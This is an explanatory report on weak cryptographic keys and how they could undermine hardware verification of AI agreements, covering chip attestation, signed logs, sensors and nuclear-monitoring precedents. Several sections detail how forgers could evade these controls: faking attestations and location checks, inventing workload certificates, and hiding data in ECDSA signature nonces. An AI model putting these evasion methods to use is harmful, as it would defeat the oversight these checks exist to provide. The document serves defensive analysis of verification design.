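The simplest check is to look for duplicate keys. Two people who generate keys properly will never get the same one, so a match between unrelated owners suggests a shortage of randomness. Debian's bug produced many such matches. Lenstra and colleagues found that 4.3% of the certificates they examined shared an RSA modulus with at least one other. Many of these matches were harmless, because an owner may renew a certificate without changing the key, or appear under several names. The researchers couldn't reliably tell these cases from the dangerous ones. The check also misses weak keys that are all different, such as Infineon's.

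A blocklist contains keys already known to be weak, or their fingerprints. Checking a key against it is fast and rarely gives a false alarm. More than three years after Debian announced its bug, Lenstra and colleagues found that 30,097 keys in their collection were on the Debian blocklists. But a blocklist covers only the keys its makers thought to generate. The certificate issuer SSL.com checked customers' keys against a list of Debian weak keys, yet issued a certificate for a weak key that the list lacked. SSL.com reported to Mozilla in 2020 that it had revoked the certificate within 24 hours of learning about it.

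Computing greatest common divisors can reveal weak keys that are on no list. None of the 12,934 numbers that Lenstra and colleagues factored appeared on the Debian blocklists. The method works only if the collection includes another key with the same prime, so a router's key may pass one year and fail the next because the collection now includes a second router's key that shares a prime with it. The method also fails on Infineon's keys, which almost never share a prime. When two keys have both primes in common, it doesn't reveal those primes to an outsider, because the greatest common divisor is then *N*, which is already public.

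Patterns in an RSA public key can show where it came from, even if it shares no prime factor with other keys. In *The Million-Key Question* (2016), Švenda, Nemec and colleagues generated more than 60 million RSA key pairs with 22 software libraries and 16 types of smart card. They found that different ways of choosing primes left different patterns in the public modulus *N*, often clear enough to identify the probable source.

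OpenSSL, for example, rejects a prime *p* if *p* − 1 is divisible by 3, so each of its large primes leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. An RSA modulus is the product of two primes, so one made by OpenSSL leaves the same remainder as 2 × 2 = 4, which is 1. About half of the moduli made without this rule also leave 1, so one key proves little. But if a device or program had no such rule, the chance that 20 of its moduli would all leave 1 is only about one in a million.

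OpenSSL's pattern is harmless, so a fingerprint does not mean the keys are weak. Fingerprints still help someone who has to find every product that used a faulty library, especially if the manufacturers don't know or won't disclose which library they used.

Issuers can run some of these checks before they certify a key. A draft rule from the CA/Browser Forum (2022), where certificate issuers and browser makers set common standards, required issuers to reject customers' keys with known weaknesses and named the ROCA test as one check. This wording did not cover eMudhra's weak keys, which were the issuer's own.

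All these methods need a collection of keys. Without one for TPMs and many other devices, a weakness there may escape every check.

### Looking for a pattern nobody has seen

Some researchers search for keys that look strange without knowing what made them that way. Böck, who develops badkeys, a tool that checks public keys for known weaknesses, had collected a very large number of keys for it. Ryan worked with Böck to search this collection for RSA moduli with too many zero bits. Some had blocks of zeros at regular intervals, and Ryan found a way to factor them, described in *Factoring "short-sleeve" RSA keys with polynomials* (2026).

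An example in decimal shows how. Suppose *N* = 6,011,003. Its groups of three digits, 6, 011 and 003, are all small, which suggests writing it as an expression in *x*, where *x* = 1,000:

6*x*² + 11*x* + 3 = (3*x* + 1) × (2*x* + 3)

Factoring an expression like this is easy even when factoring a long number is not. Putting 1,000 back in place of *x* gives the primes 3,001 and 2,003. This works because both primes also consist mostly of zeros. Ordinary primes have no such gaps, so their expressions have large coefficients and do not split this way.

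Ryan and Böck recovered 603 RSA private keys and 74 DSA keys. They traced one of the two patterns to CompleteFTP, whose code for large numbers confused two data types and filled only part of each block with random bits. This bug was separate from the program's later mistake with swapped exponents. The other pattern appeared in expired certificates belonging to companies such as Yahoo and Verizon, and its cause is still unknown. The researchers didn't need to know about CompleteFTP's bug in advance, but they had to guess that too many zeros might indicate a flaw.

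Böck had also considered the weakness in eMudhra's keys. In November 2025, eleven months before Wayne's report, Theo Buehler suggested that badkeys should look for elliptic-curve keys with small private values. Böck agreed and wrote a script that generated the keys for values up to 16 on the most common curves. He now had eMudhra's key 4 on his laptop, and badkeys automatically scanned a collection that included eMudhra's certificates. It would have found the match if Böck had added the new keys to the blocklist.

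Only one of the eight weak keys was below 16, but finding it would surely have led people to check the others. Böck held back because a blocklist seemed clumsy, since it would have to include every small value on every curve, and hoped to find a method that covered a large range without a long list.

One such method, called baby-step giant-step, begins by storing *G*, 2*G* and so on up to 15*G*. The program then subtracts 16*G* from the public key repeatedly until the result is one of the stored points. For a private key of 237, this takes 14 subtractions, because 237 = 14 × 16 + 13, and 13*G* is stored. The number of steps grows only with the square root of the range, so about 2 million steps are enough to check every private key up to a trillion. Heninger recommended a related method that needs less memory, but Böck found it too complicated to add quickly and spent the following months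 on the RSA keys with too many zeros.

There were other near misses. The badkeys blocklist already included two P-384 keys with private values of 2 and 3, which Google had published as test examples. Google's researchers had also released a checking tool in 2022 with some tests for weak elliptic-curve keys, but Böck overlooked those tests when he looked at the tool for ideas.

Böck's experience is partly reassuring, because people who knew the field had thought of the right check long before the fault became public. But nobody had the job of running it on the keys that mattered most, even though it would have taken eMudhra, its auditors or any browser maker less than a second.

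### AI tools in the search

AI tools made this kind of work much easier in 2026. eMudhra said that Wayne had reportedly used them to recover its keys. On the day of the report, Wayne told Böck about several minor faults in badkeys itself, and Böck thought Wayne had probably found those with AI too. Recovering a one-byte key takes no special skill, so the tools more likely helped with the tedious work of thinking of many possible mistakes, writing a check for each and running all the checks on a large collection.

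AI tools can also find faults in the libraries before anyone sees a weak key. AISLE, a company that searches code with AI, found all twelve flaws listed in OpenSSL's January 2026 security advisory. Many experts had studied the code since the Heartbleed bug in 2014, so a quick human review would not have caught these flaws.

One of the twelve flaws affected signatures directly. With some signature systems, an OpenSSL command read only the first 16 megabytes of a file and reported success. Someone who signed a larger file would have thought the signature covered all of it, but anyone could change the data after the first 16 megabytes without making the check fail. The private key was sound, but as with a weak key, no error revealed the problem.

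Attackers can use the same tools on public keys and open-source code, which are available to everyone. Defenders have to find and repair every flaw, because one useful flaw is enough for an attacker. As with ROCA, outsiders needed little time once they knew a flaw existed. Several had recovered eMudhra's keys by 20 October, three days after Wayne's report. eMudhra knew of no evidence that anyone had done so earlier, but its public keys had been available for about 18 months, and an attacker could have tested them on a private computer without leaving a trace.

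Easier searches should still help defenders more when they can act before a key goes into use. An issuer can check a new key and discard it if it fails. Someone who finds the same weakness a year later may have to replace thousands of certificates, and can't be sure that every old signature is genuine.

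## Attestation chips in AI verification and the keys they depend on

In 2025, Baker and colleagues proposed a six-layer plan for verifying AI agreements. It covers large projects, in which thousands of high-end AI chips run for months. The prover declares its data centres and what it used them for. Each layer must then check whether the declared work happened as described, whether it followed the rules, whether the declared chips did anything else, and whether the prover has large numbers of undeclared chips.

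| Layer | Source of evidence | Does it need cryptographic keys? |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip features | Records that AI chips sign about their own work | Yes, in every chip |
| Network taps | Separate devices that copy data passing between chips | Yes, if the devices sign their logs or the traffic is encrypted |
| Analog sensors | Readings such as power use, compared with the declared work | Yes, if the readings cross a network the prover controls |
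| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report violations | Not when they meet the verifier in person |
| Interviews | Staff who reveal violations under questioning | No |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages and hacking | Not to authenticate the evidence |

Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent" because each has its own assumptions and weaknesses. A flaw in AI chips, for example, would not stop an employee from reporting a secret project. The human layers also protect the technical ones. A state trying to defeat the on-chip layer might need people to find a hardware weakness, tamper with chips or alter a design at the factory, and any of them could reveal the plan. Weak keys reduce this protection because someone who can calculate private keys from public ones never has to touch a chip, and very few people need to know.

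The three technical layers are harder to keep separate. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of their mechanisms have the same security problems, which "may be amenable to shared solutions". One secure processor design might serve AI chips, network taps and sensors. That would save years of work, but a flaw in how the design generates keys would weaken all three layers at once.

### What exists so far

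Attestation is already commercially available. NVIDIA added it to its graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, with the Hopper generation. Cloud customers can use it to check a rented machine before sending it private data. By August 2026 it also covered systems with several of the newer Blackwell GPUs and encrypted links between them, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

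Checking a state's compliance this way is much less advanced. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. Developers have also published a limited tool for signing records of how a model was trained. In April 2026, Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones treaties most need are the least mature. For example, counting calculations securely inside a chip still needed basic development. Ansari cites one estimate that the engineering would take 18 months to four years and wide deployment another four years. International proposals were still concepts or in early negotiation.

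Commercial attestation also assumes a weaker opponent than treaty inspectors might face. NVIDIA's design is meant to withstand someone who controls the surrounding computer, but not someone who opens the chip package to probe its wiring. Under a treaty, the suspected cheat may own the chip and have a state's budget and years to attack it.

### How a chip reports what it is running

NVIDIA publishes only part of its design. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked out more of the design for the H100, a Hopper GPU, from patents, open-source drivers and messages they intercepted between NVIDIA's software and the chip.

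At the factory, NVIDIA burns a different private key, called the device identity key, into fuses on each chip. Nobody can change the key later. According to NVIDIA's patents, only one small security processor on the chip can read it.

The Open Compute Project's *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (2023), an industry specification for data-centre hardware, allows two ways to produce the secret seed behind such a key. The device can generate the seed itself, which requires its own random number generator to work at the time of manufacture. Alternatively, a secure facility can generate the seed and load it into the device, so one random number generator may supply a whole production run. The maker then certifies the matching public key with its issuing key.

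Each time the chip starts, it performs a check called secure boot: it verifies NVIDIA's signature on its firmware, the low-level software that controls it, and runs only firmware that passes. The chip also measures the firmware by hashing it. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), a paper on running AI confidentially, the GPU calculates a second key pair, the attestation key, during start-up and signs its public half with the identity key.

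To request a report, the verifier sends the chip a nonce. The chip signs its measurements and the nonce with the attestation key, then returns them. The nonce stops the prover from resending an old, good report after changing the firmware, because that report would contain the wrong nonce.

The verifier then follows the chain of certificates from the attestation key up to NVIDIA and uses an NVIDIA service to check whether any of the certificates have been revoked. Next, it checks the signature on the report and then compares the measurements with a list of expected values. If everything matches, the verifier concludes that a genuine NVIDIA chip is running the expected firmware.

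A GPU also depends on the main processor (CPU) of its computer, which needs its own attestation. On the Blackwell systems, the verifier combines the GPU's report with one from an Intel CPU, and each report traces back to the manufacturer of its chip. The verifier needs both reports to be true, so neither manufacturer is a backup for the other. Gu and colleagues point out that code and data pass through the protected part of the CPU on their way to the GPU, so an attacker who breaks into that part also defeats the GPU's protection.

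### Where randomness enters

| Step | Value | Randomness needed |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Device secret and identity key | Once, for the life of the chip |
| Certification | Maker's issuing key | Once, for every chip it certifies |
| Measurement | Hashes of the firmware | None |
| Start-up | Attestation key | None beyond the secrets it comes from |
| Request | Verifier's nonce | Each time, but it need not be secret |
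| Signed report | Nonce inside an ECDSA signature | Each time, and it must be secret, unless the chip calculates it deterministically |
| Encrypted link between CPU and GPU | Session keys | Each session |

The first row matters most, because the attestation key can't have more entropy than the device secret. Restarting the chip or updating its firmware may change the attestation key but won't make it stronger.

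Signing carries a separate risk because ECDSA depends on secret nonces. NVIDIA lists ECDSA on the P-384 curve as the signature method for several components of its servers. In 2020, researchers recovered private keys from Intel's TPM by timing its signatures, although the TPM had a high security certification. A verifier who requests frequent reports gives the chip's owner more signatures to time.

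### What a weak device key would undo

Much of the research on AI chips concerns how to stop their owners from extracting keys. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses enclosures that erase the keys or shatter the chip when someone tries to open the enclosure. These protect a key that exists only inside the chip, but not one that an outsider can calculate from the public key.

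If someone learned a chip's private key, verifiers would first lose the ability to confirm the chip's identity. Anyone with the key can pass the chip's identity checks from another computer, so a verifier might count a chip as present after its owner had moved it to a secret site. Some proposals would also have AI chips check one another's identities before exchanging data, to limit the size of a cluster. A chip with a false identity could be used to exceed that limit.

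A forger could also fake the report on the firmware, as with the TPMs that had Infineon's flaw. Secure boot would still work, since it relies on the maker's firmware-signing key, not the device key. But people have bypassed secure boot in products from Apple, SpaceX and NVIDIA. Attestation is supposed to reveal such a bypass, but it might not if the device key is weak.

Location checks also rely on the device's private key. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, checks the signature on the answer and measures the round-trip delay. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so an answer that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from at most 1,500 kilometres away. This locates the private key, and it locates the chip only if nobody else has that key. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore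 call protecting the private key the main security issue for this method. NVIDIA's existing attestation does not establish where a machine is (*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, 2026), so location checks would be a new use of the device key.

The greatest loss would be in workload certificates, which Baker and colleagues propose as the core of the on-chip layer. A workload certificate is a chip's signed statement of how it produced a result, for example that it trained a certain model with certain code and data. The prover declares the work in a fixed format, including where in memory the model and data will be. Software that secure boot keeps in place then either compares the declaration with what the chip does or signs a log so the verifier can compare them later.

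A prover might also sign honest certificates for permitted work and hide its other work. Baker and colleagues suggest several defences. The chip could count its certificates in storage that the owner can't alter, and report the count with a signature. Each certificate could also state how many chip-hours the work took, so the verifier could add them up and look for missing time. A weak key would undermine both of these defences, because a forger could sign a false count and invent certificates to fill the missing hours.

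The verifier could still catch some forgeries by rerunning random parts of the declared work on its own computers, because invented results would not match. The forger would then need false records that gave the right results when rerun. Researchers have found ways to produce such records without doing the declared training, and Baker and colleagues consider it unclear which extra tests would be enough to catch them.

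### One chip, a product line or the maker's key

An agreement covering many thousands of chips could tolerate one with a weak key if the verifier only wanted a rough total. But O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised chips could secretly pass data between clusters that are supposed to be separate. Those clusters could then train one large model together, even though each appeared to be within its limit.

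A fault in a whole product line would be far more serious. Firmware updates can't replace a key in a chip's fuses, and the Open Compute Project advises against changing identity keys after manufacture. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023. Replacing that many at $30,000 each would cost about $120 billion.

The cost of breaking each key might not deter a state. NVIDIA's elliptic-curve keys can't have the ROCA flaw, but the cost of breaking a key with that flaw gives a sense of scale. At $20,000 per key, breaking the keys of 10,000 chips would cost $200 million. The chips would cost $300 million, so a state that could afford them could probably afford to break their keys too.

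O'Gara and colleagues recommend a registry of the chips' public keys, which could reveal some faults of this kind. If a bad generator could produce only 2^32 identity keys, a million chips would contain about 116 matching pairs. With 2^40 possible keys, which a state could still search, there would be about a 63% chance of no match.

A weak issuing key would affect even chips whose own keys were good. Anyone who calculated it could certify devices that never existed, and the verifier would accept their reports as coming from genuine hardware. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest that each party monitoring the manufacturing publish its own table of device public keys, which others would compare. A verifier could then reject an invented chip even if it had a valid certificate. The tables would not help against weak device keys, because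 those keys would be listed like any others.

Chip makers also sign the lists of expected measurements, and anyone with the private signing key could make altered firmware look approved. The IETF's *nvidia endorsement distribution api* page shows an NVIDIA certificate for signing such lists that is valid from January 2025 to December 2039. Verifiers may therefore rely on that key for longer than the hardware stays in use.

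The effect could reach the network-tap layer too. Petrie and Aarne see the network card, which handles traffic between a computer and the rest of the data centre, as a promising place for an independent monitor. But NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes attestation in several NVIDIA network cards and in the switches that connect its GPUs. If the monitor is an NVIDIA card, the card and the GPU it monitors may both depend on how NVIDIA makes and certifies keys. Data centres can also use cards from other makers, so the choice of card would partly determine how independent the two layers are.

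### Caliptra and other shared roots of trust

A chip's root of trust is the part that holds its identity key and makes the first measurements, and every later check depends on it. Manufacturers can each design their own or share a design. In 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that chip makers can build into their own processors. OpenTitan, a project that Google helped start, is another open design. Ansari notes that one group of researchers has recommended using either design in the processor that would monitor an AI chip. If the monitor and the AI chip both used Caliptra, they might generate their keys in the same way.

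Each manufacturer that builds Caliptra into a chip supplies the physical noise source, so a fault there might affect only that company's chips. But all chips that use Caliptra's built-in random number generator share the digital logic that turns noise into random numbers, and Caliptra took much of that logic from OpenTitan. An AI chip with Caliptra and a monitor with OpenTitan would therefore be less independent of each other than the different names suggest.

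The argument for an open design is that more people can examine it. One expert told Baker and colleagues about a hardware security laboratory that does 90% of its attack testing on open-source systems, because they are easier to study and their developers are more willing to make changes. By contrast, Gu and colleagues could not establish even which processor in NVIDIA's design performs attestation, because NVIDIA engineers named one in a talk and the company named another in its patents. Outsiders who don't know which processor it is can hardly check how it handles keys.

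Open code can still contain serious flaws for a long time, as Debian's OpenSSL package did, and a flaw in a common design affects every product that uses it. O'Gara and colleagues therefore favour a variety of designs, so that an attacker who defeats one can attack only a fraction of all chips. Publishing a design also doesn't prove that a chip uses it. Baker and colleagues warn that a manufacturer could include an open root of trust as a decoy while the chip actually relied on another circuit.

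Suppose four manufacturers each design their own root of trust, and each design has a 4% chance of a serious flaw in how it generates keys. The chance that at least one is flawed is about 15%, but the chance that all four are is less than 3 in a million. Now suppose they share a design that has had more scrutiny and has only a 1% chance of a flaw. A prover who could choose any manufacturer's chips would have a 1% chance of finding a flawed one instead of 15%, but if the shared design failed, all four manufacturers' chips would be flawed. A shared design may therefore be the better choice for the AI chips, but it is a poor choice to use the same design in the devices that check them.

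### When the verifier does not trust the designer

In an agreement between the United States and China, each side would probably have to rely on some chips designed by the other side's companies. Baker and colleagues identify two problems with keys in this situation. The designer can normally sign firmware updates and could abuse that authority, and the verifier needs some assurance that the chip generated its own keys securely. For the first problem, they propose revoking the designer's signing key and suggest that the verifier could approve firmware instead. They list secure key generation as a challenge but give no procedure for it.

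O'Gara and colleagues recommend generating keys on the device, as Estonia required for its identity cards. This guards against the factory keeping copies, but the verifier then has to trust the designer's random number generator, much as Estonians had to trust Infineon's library.

The Open Compute Project requires makers to follow NIST's rules on entropy and to state the minimum strength of their keys. Rivals would still need to verify such a statement.

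Baker and colleagues suggest taking randomly chosen chips apart layer by layer, scanning them with an electron microscope and comparing the circuits with the published design, though they list the comparison as an unsolved research problem. Even a perfect match would be only partial evidence, because a scan can show that a noise circuit is present but not how unpredictable its output is. If the factory loaded the seed from outside, nothing in the chip would show whether someone had kept a copy.

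Petrie and Aarne require their monitoring processor to have a secure random number generator. To guard against hidden flaws, they also suggest buying processors from three manufacturers, giving them the same instructions and comparing the results. That works for calculations with one right answer. But three sound processors will each generate a different random key, so a mismatch doesn't show whether any of the keys is weak.

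The chip could instead derive its key from small physical differences between enclosures, such as the electrical properties of a mesh in the walls. Opening the enclosure would change the mesh and destroy the key. The chip would not need a stored seed, but the verifier would still have to find out how much the enclosures differ and whether the manufacturer could have measured each one before delivery.

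## Signed logs and sensor data in AI verification

A verifier would need records of what thousands of AI chips did over several months, and measurements to check those records against. Scher and Thiergart suggest that data centres keep a registry of their chips' work, which the verifier could check for missing chip-hours. That check fails if someone can secretly alter the registry, or the readings from the power meters, network taps and cameras used to confirm it.

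### A log with three entries

Hashes can link the entries of a log. The log software hashes the first entry, then hashes each later entry together with the previous hash. The latest hash depends on every entry, so one signature on it covers the whole log.

Suppose three entries record 40, 90 and 20 chip-hours. A toy hash function multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new entry and keeps the remainder after division by 101.

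| Entry | Chip-hours | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 7 × 0 + 40 = 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 90 | 7 × 40 + 90 = 370 | 67 |
| 3 | 20 | 7 × 67 + 20 = 489 | 85 |

The device signs 85. If someone later reduces the second entry from 90 to 30, its hash becomes 7 and the final hash becomes 69, which doesn't match the signature. With this toy function, a cheater could restore the final hash to 85 by also changing the third entry to 36. With a real hash function, finding such a substitute is infeasible.

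If the signing key is weak, someone who calculates the private key can sign 69, and a verifier who sees the log for the first time can't tell that the original hash was 85. But a verifier who received 85 when the device produced it, and kept a copy, will still notice the edit, because the altered log hashes to 69 whatever signature comes with it. This check depends on the hash function and the verifier's own copy, so it still works when the key is compromised.

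The stored hash doesn't show that the entries were true when the device wrote them, and it doesn't cover later entries. A forger could leave the first three entries alone and write two different versions of the fourth, both correctly linked to 85 and with valid signatures. The verifier could not tell which version was real, or whether the device had written either. If the verifier collects a hash once a month, the forger has up to a month to rewrite the newest entries. Hourly collection, or an hourly timestamp from a trustworthy outside service, would cut that to an hour.

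The damage also depends on who was meant to hold the private key. If the prover's own server signs the log, the prover can still rewrite it, but two conflicting signed versions would be evidence of cheating. A weak key undermines that evidence because the prover can blame a forger, and may be right, since a rival could have forged the second version to start a dispute. If a sealed chip or sensor signs the log, the signature is meant to keep the prover from changing it, and a weak key could let the prover sign an altered log.

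### Authenticating a sensor

*Authentication in Arms Control* (Tolk, 2015) explains that authentication has two meanings in that field. Inspectors want confidence that the equipment measures accurately. They also want to know that the data came from that equipment at the stated time and that nobody has altered it since. Signing keys help only with the second. A camera will sign an image of a photograph placed in front of its lens, and a power meter will sign readings from a cable that supplies only half the chips. A network tap can sign a perfect copy of the traffic on one cable while the chips exchange data over another.

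The simplest way to authenticate readings uses a secret key that the sensor and the verifier share. The sensor hashes each reading together with the key and sends the result, called a tag, with the reading. The verifier repeats the calculation and compares the tags. In a comparison for a conference of the CTBTO, the nuclear test-ban organisation, Mukhortova lists this method as faster than signatures and needing no certificates. But anyone who can check a tag can also make one. A state accused of cheating could therefore claim that the verifier had invented the readings, and an outside judge could not tell from the tags whether that was true. Signatures avoid this dispute as long as the private key stays secret.

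Nuclear inspectors have used both methods. Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, developed an electronic seal for containers of nuclear material that reports when someone breaks its loop of optical fibre. Coram, Hymel and colleagues describe four generations of the design in *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption*. They treat the facility's operator as an adversary because the seal's messages pass through the operator's building to reach the inspectors.

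Staff loaded two shared keys into each first-generation seal by hand, one for authentication and one for encryption, and separately loaded the same keys into the inspectors' computer. A thief could copy the keys along the way. But the method saved battery power and needed only simple electronics, which inspectors could more easily examine for hidden features.

The second-generation seal created its own signing key pair, kept the private key inside and erased it if someone tried to open the case. But it sent its public key over the operator's network. The operator could replace that key with its own, then alter the seal's reports and sign them again. In the third generation, a device controlled by the inspectors signs each seal's public key in a secure place before the seal goes into use, so the operator can no longer replace it.

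These changes made theft harder, but they also moved key generation into a small battery-powered device, where a shortage of randomness is harder to notice. The fourth generation also creates encryption keys automatically, with the seal and the inspectors' computer each supplying half. A predictable generator in the seal can expose the whole key, even if the computer's randomness is good, because the computer encrypts its half with a temporary public key from the seal. An eavesdropper can calculate the matching private key, decrypt the computer's half and guess the seal's half.

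### Who makes the keys in nuclear monitoring

Sandia had faced a similar problem with seismic sensors, which one country would install at another's test site to detect forbidden nuclear explosions. The textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* describes the design. Engineers would put the sensors in a steel tube, lower it into a drill hole and fill the hole with concrete. The seismometers could then detect most attempts to tamper with the package. The package would use RSA to sign the seismometers' output, about 100 million bits a day.

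The designers assumed that both countries would lie. The host might replace the record of an explosion with a recording of quiet ground, and the monitoring country might fake an explosion. Either could also disown a genuine signature by claiming that the official who generated the key had defected and someone had forged the message. The package had to generate its own keys after both countries had sealed it, so that no official ever had them. If those keys were weak, either country could again claim that someone else had signed.

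The host also wanted to make sure that the messages contained only seismic data. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (1985), by Gustavus Simmons, who led Sandia's work on cryptography, explains why a shared key made this difficult. A host who received the key in advance could forge messages, while a host who received it afterwards could not check a message until it had left the country. With a key pair, the host could use the public key to check each message before sending it on, but could not forge one.

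Whichever country built the package, the other would suspect hidden functions. One proposed solution was for the builder to make several and let the other country choose some to take apart. If one of ten packages has a hidden transmitter, taking apart nine at random gives a 90% chance of finding it. But a key-generation mistake in the design would be in all ten, and the examiners would have to recognise it as a mistake. Infineon's customers would have found the same library in every card they took apart.

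Simmons later proposed linking separate authentication channels in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*. Each participant would need to trust only the part it contributed, and an undetectable forgery would require all of them to cooperate. For AI sensors, this would help only if the parts generated their keys in different ways. If both countries used the same faulty library, an outsider could calculate both private keys.

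#### Test-ban stations

The CTBTO collects data from monitoring stations around the world. A country that tested a nuclear bomb might want to suppress readings from its own stations, while its rivals might want to fake evidence of a test. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, a Sandia report, recommended public-key methods for treaties with many members. With a shared key, every country that could check a station's data could also forge it.

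Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes how the stations sign their data. A security token generates each station's key pair, and the operator uploads the public key to the CTBTO's certificate issuer. The station signs with ECDSA, and both the CTBTO's data centre and national centres check the signatures. If a signature fails, the data centre doesn't use that data to detect explosions. Commands to the station, such as one to calibrate its instruments, also need signatures.

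Operators at the stations start key generation, and the host country may have nominated them. The CTBTO asked member states to nominate operators for its *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*, held in April 2026, where they would learn to generate key pairs and request certificates. The course covered equipment from Güralp, Nanometrics and Kinemetrics. A faulty key generator from one of these manufacturers would affect only some stations, unless all three used code from the same library.

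The CTBTO uses other safeguards besides signatures. Its equipment sits in locked vaults or cabinets with switches that report when someone opens them. Analysts also look for sudden changes in a station's background noise and compare its signals with those from other stations. A large underground explosion shakes the ground in many countries, so a host trying to hide one would have to forge data from stations beyond its borders. Verifiers would have no such worldwide signal from an AI data centre, whose power use is best measured close to the building.

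#### IAEA cameras and seals

The IAEA monitors nuclear facilities with more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. The cameras authenticate their images because inspectors worry that a state might remove nuclear material and send old pictures to hide the loss. They also encrypt the images, since states don't want other countries to see inside their facilities.

Many of the agency's instruments could sign their data in the same way. *The IAEA's Universal Instrument Token* (Naumann, Schwier and colleagues, 2014) describes a small device that connects to an instrument, usually through a USB port, stores its private key and signs its data. The agency's enrolment tools generate the private keys, and its certificate issuer certifies the public ones. This saves the agency from designing a signing system for every instrument and keeps key generation out of the inspected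 state's hands. However, a fault in the enrolment tools could affect cameras, radiation detectors and other equipment together. Naumann and colleagues considered the system impractical to defeat "provided that the correct procedures are followed", but eMudhra blamed its one-byte keys on a mistake in such a procedure.

*Beyond the Next Generation Surveillance System* expects the next generation of IAEA cameras to work for at least ten years after installation, so a fault in their key generation could affect a decade of evidence.

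Some seals work without cryptographic keys. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* describes metal seals that inspectors identify by random scratches and smears of solder inside the cap. An inspector photographs these marks before using the seal and compares the photographs with the seal after removal. Another seal contains a bundle of optical fibres whose ends form a random pattern, which an inspector can check on site. A weakness in a cryptographic library would not help a forger, who would have to copy the seal itself.

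### Messages hidden in signatures

Even if a sensor signs only true readings, its signatures can carry a secret message. Simmons found this in 1978 while studying a plan to let the Soviet Union count American missiles without learning where they were. The United States would move 100 missiles among 1,000 silos, and a Soviet device in each silo would report whether a missile was there. Ten bits hidden in a report's signature would be enough to identify the silo, because 2^10 is 1,024, and the Soviet Union could then learn which silos to attack.

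The simplest version of the trick uses two secret signing keys that both work with the same public key. The device signs with one key to send a hidden 0 and with the other to send a hidden 1. The host checks the signature and sees only the agreed report.

DSA and ECDSA make this easier because the signer chooses a new nonce for each signature. In the small DSA example given earlier, a nonce of 3 gives *r* = 5 and a nonce of 4 gives *r* = 6. The device and its accomplice could share a code in which an odd *r* means yes and an even *r* means no. The device would try random nonces until *r* has the right value. Hiding ten bits in one signature this way takes about 1,000 attempts on average, which a modern chip can make in a moment.

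An accomplice who knows the device's private key can receive much more. Rearranging the signature equation gives the nonce:

*k* = (*h* + *r* × *d*) / *s*

The device can therefore use an encrypted message as the nonce, and the accomplice can recover all of it. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) put the capacity at potentially a couple of hundred bits per signature. At 256 bits a signature and one signature a second, a sensor could leak about 2.8 megabytes a day, enough for passwords, chip locations or private keys. Stealing a large AI model this way would be slow, since each gigabyte would take about a year.

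A weak key makes the leak worse, because anyone who can calculate the private key can also read the hidden message. The prover could then find out what a verifier's sensor was leaking, but another state could too.

Where hidden messages are unacceptable, *Nuclear Command and Control* recommends a deterministic signature method such as RSA. With a fixed RSA procedure, each document has only one valid signature for a given key, so the device can't hide a message in its choice of signature. Calculating ECDSA nonces deterministically protects less well, because the host can't tell from the signature whether the device followed the rule. A drawback of RSA is that the device has to find secret primes, which is the step where Infineon's library failed.

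Some details of the missile story are uncertain. A ScienceBlogs blogger (2018) could not work out from Simmons's account how the original attack worked, and a reader doubted that Simmons had named the right missile. The US National Security Agency reportedly thought the leak would be easy to prevent in practice. The silo devices were never used, but the later signature methods show that the danger is real.

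### Choosing what to inspect

Random numbers also help verifiers decide what to check. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, a later missile treaty let the Soviets name 20 silos, which the Americans would uncover for satellites to photograph. An AI verifier could choose which log entries to rerun or which data centres to visit in the same way.

Suppose a month's log contains 1,000 entries, ten of them false, and the verifier has time to rerun 200. If the verifier picks the 200 at random, it has an 11% chance of missing all ten false entries. If the prover knows the choice before writing the log, it can put the false entries among the other 800, and the verifier will miss them all.

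The choices may look random but still be predictable. Suppose the verifier's software has 32,768 possible seeds and keeps using the same stream of numbers from month to month. A prover who knows the software can eliminate all but about 33 seeds after seeing the first entry chosen in January, and usually all but one after seeing the second. The prover can then calculate February's choices before finishing February's log.

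To prevent this, the verifier should use fresh randomness each month to choose which entries to check, and collect the log's final hash before revealing the choice. Learning the choice afterwards doesn't help the prover, because changing an entry would change the hash. If the prover suspects the verifier of picking sensitive entries and calling the choice random, the two sides can make the random choice jointly.

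### Hiding data until it is opened

A prover may want to commit to a record's contents now but show the record only if the verifier selects it. The prover can give the verifier a hash of the record, called a commitment, and reveal the record later. The verifier then hashes the revealed record and checks that the result matches the commitment.

The hash alone may not keep the record secret. If the record names one of 1,000 sites, the verifier can hash all 1,000 names and find the match. The prover should add a long random value before hashing and reveal it only when opening the record. If this value has only 32,768 possibilities, an ordinary computer can try all of the roughly 33 million combinations within minutes.

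If the randomness in a commitment is predictable, the prover loses secrecy, but the verifier's evidence is still good because the prover can't substitute another record without finding one with the same hash. A state may still refuse to give the verifier any commitments if it fears the verifier can read them early. Baker and colleagues treat such protection, for models, data and code, as a condition of any workable agreement. By contrast, if the choice of inspections is predictable, the verifier loses evidence.

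### One module in three devices

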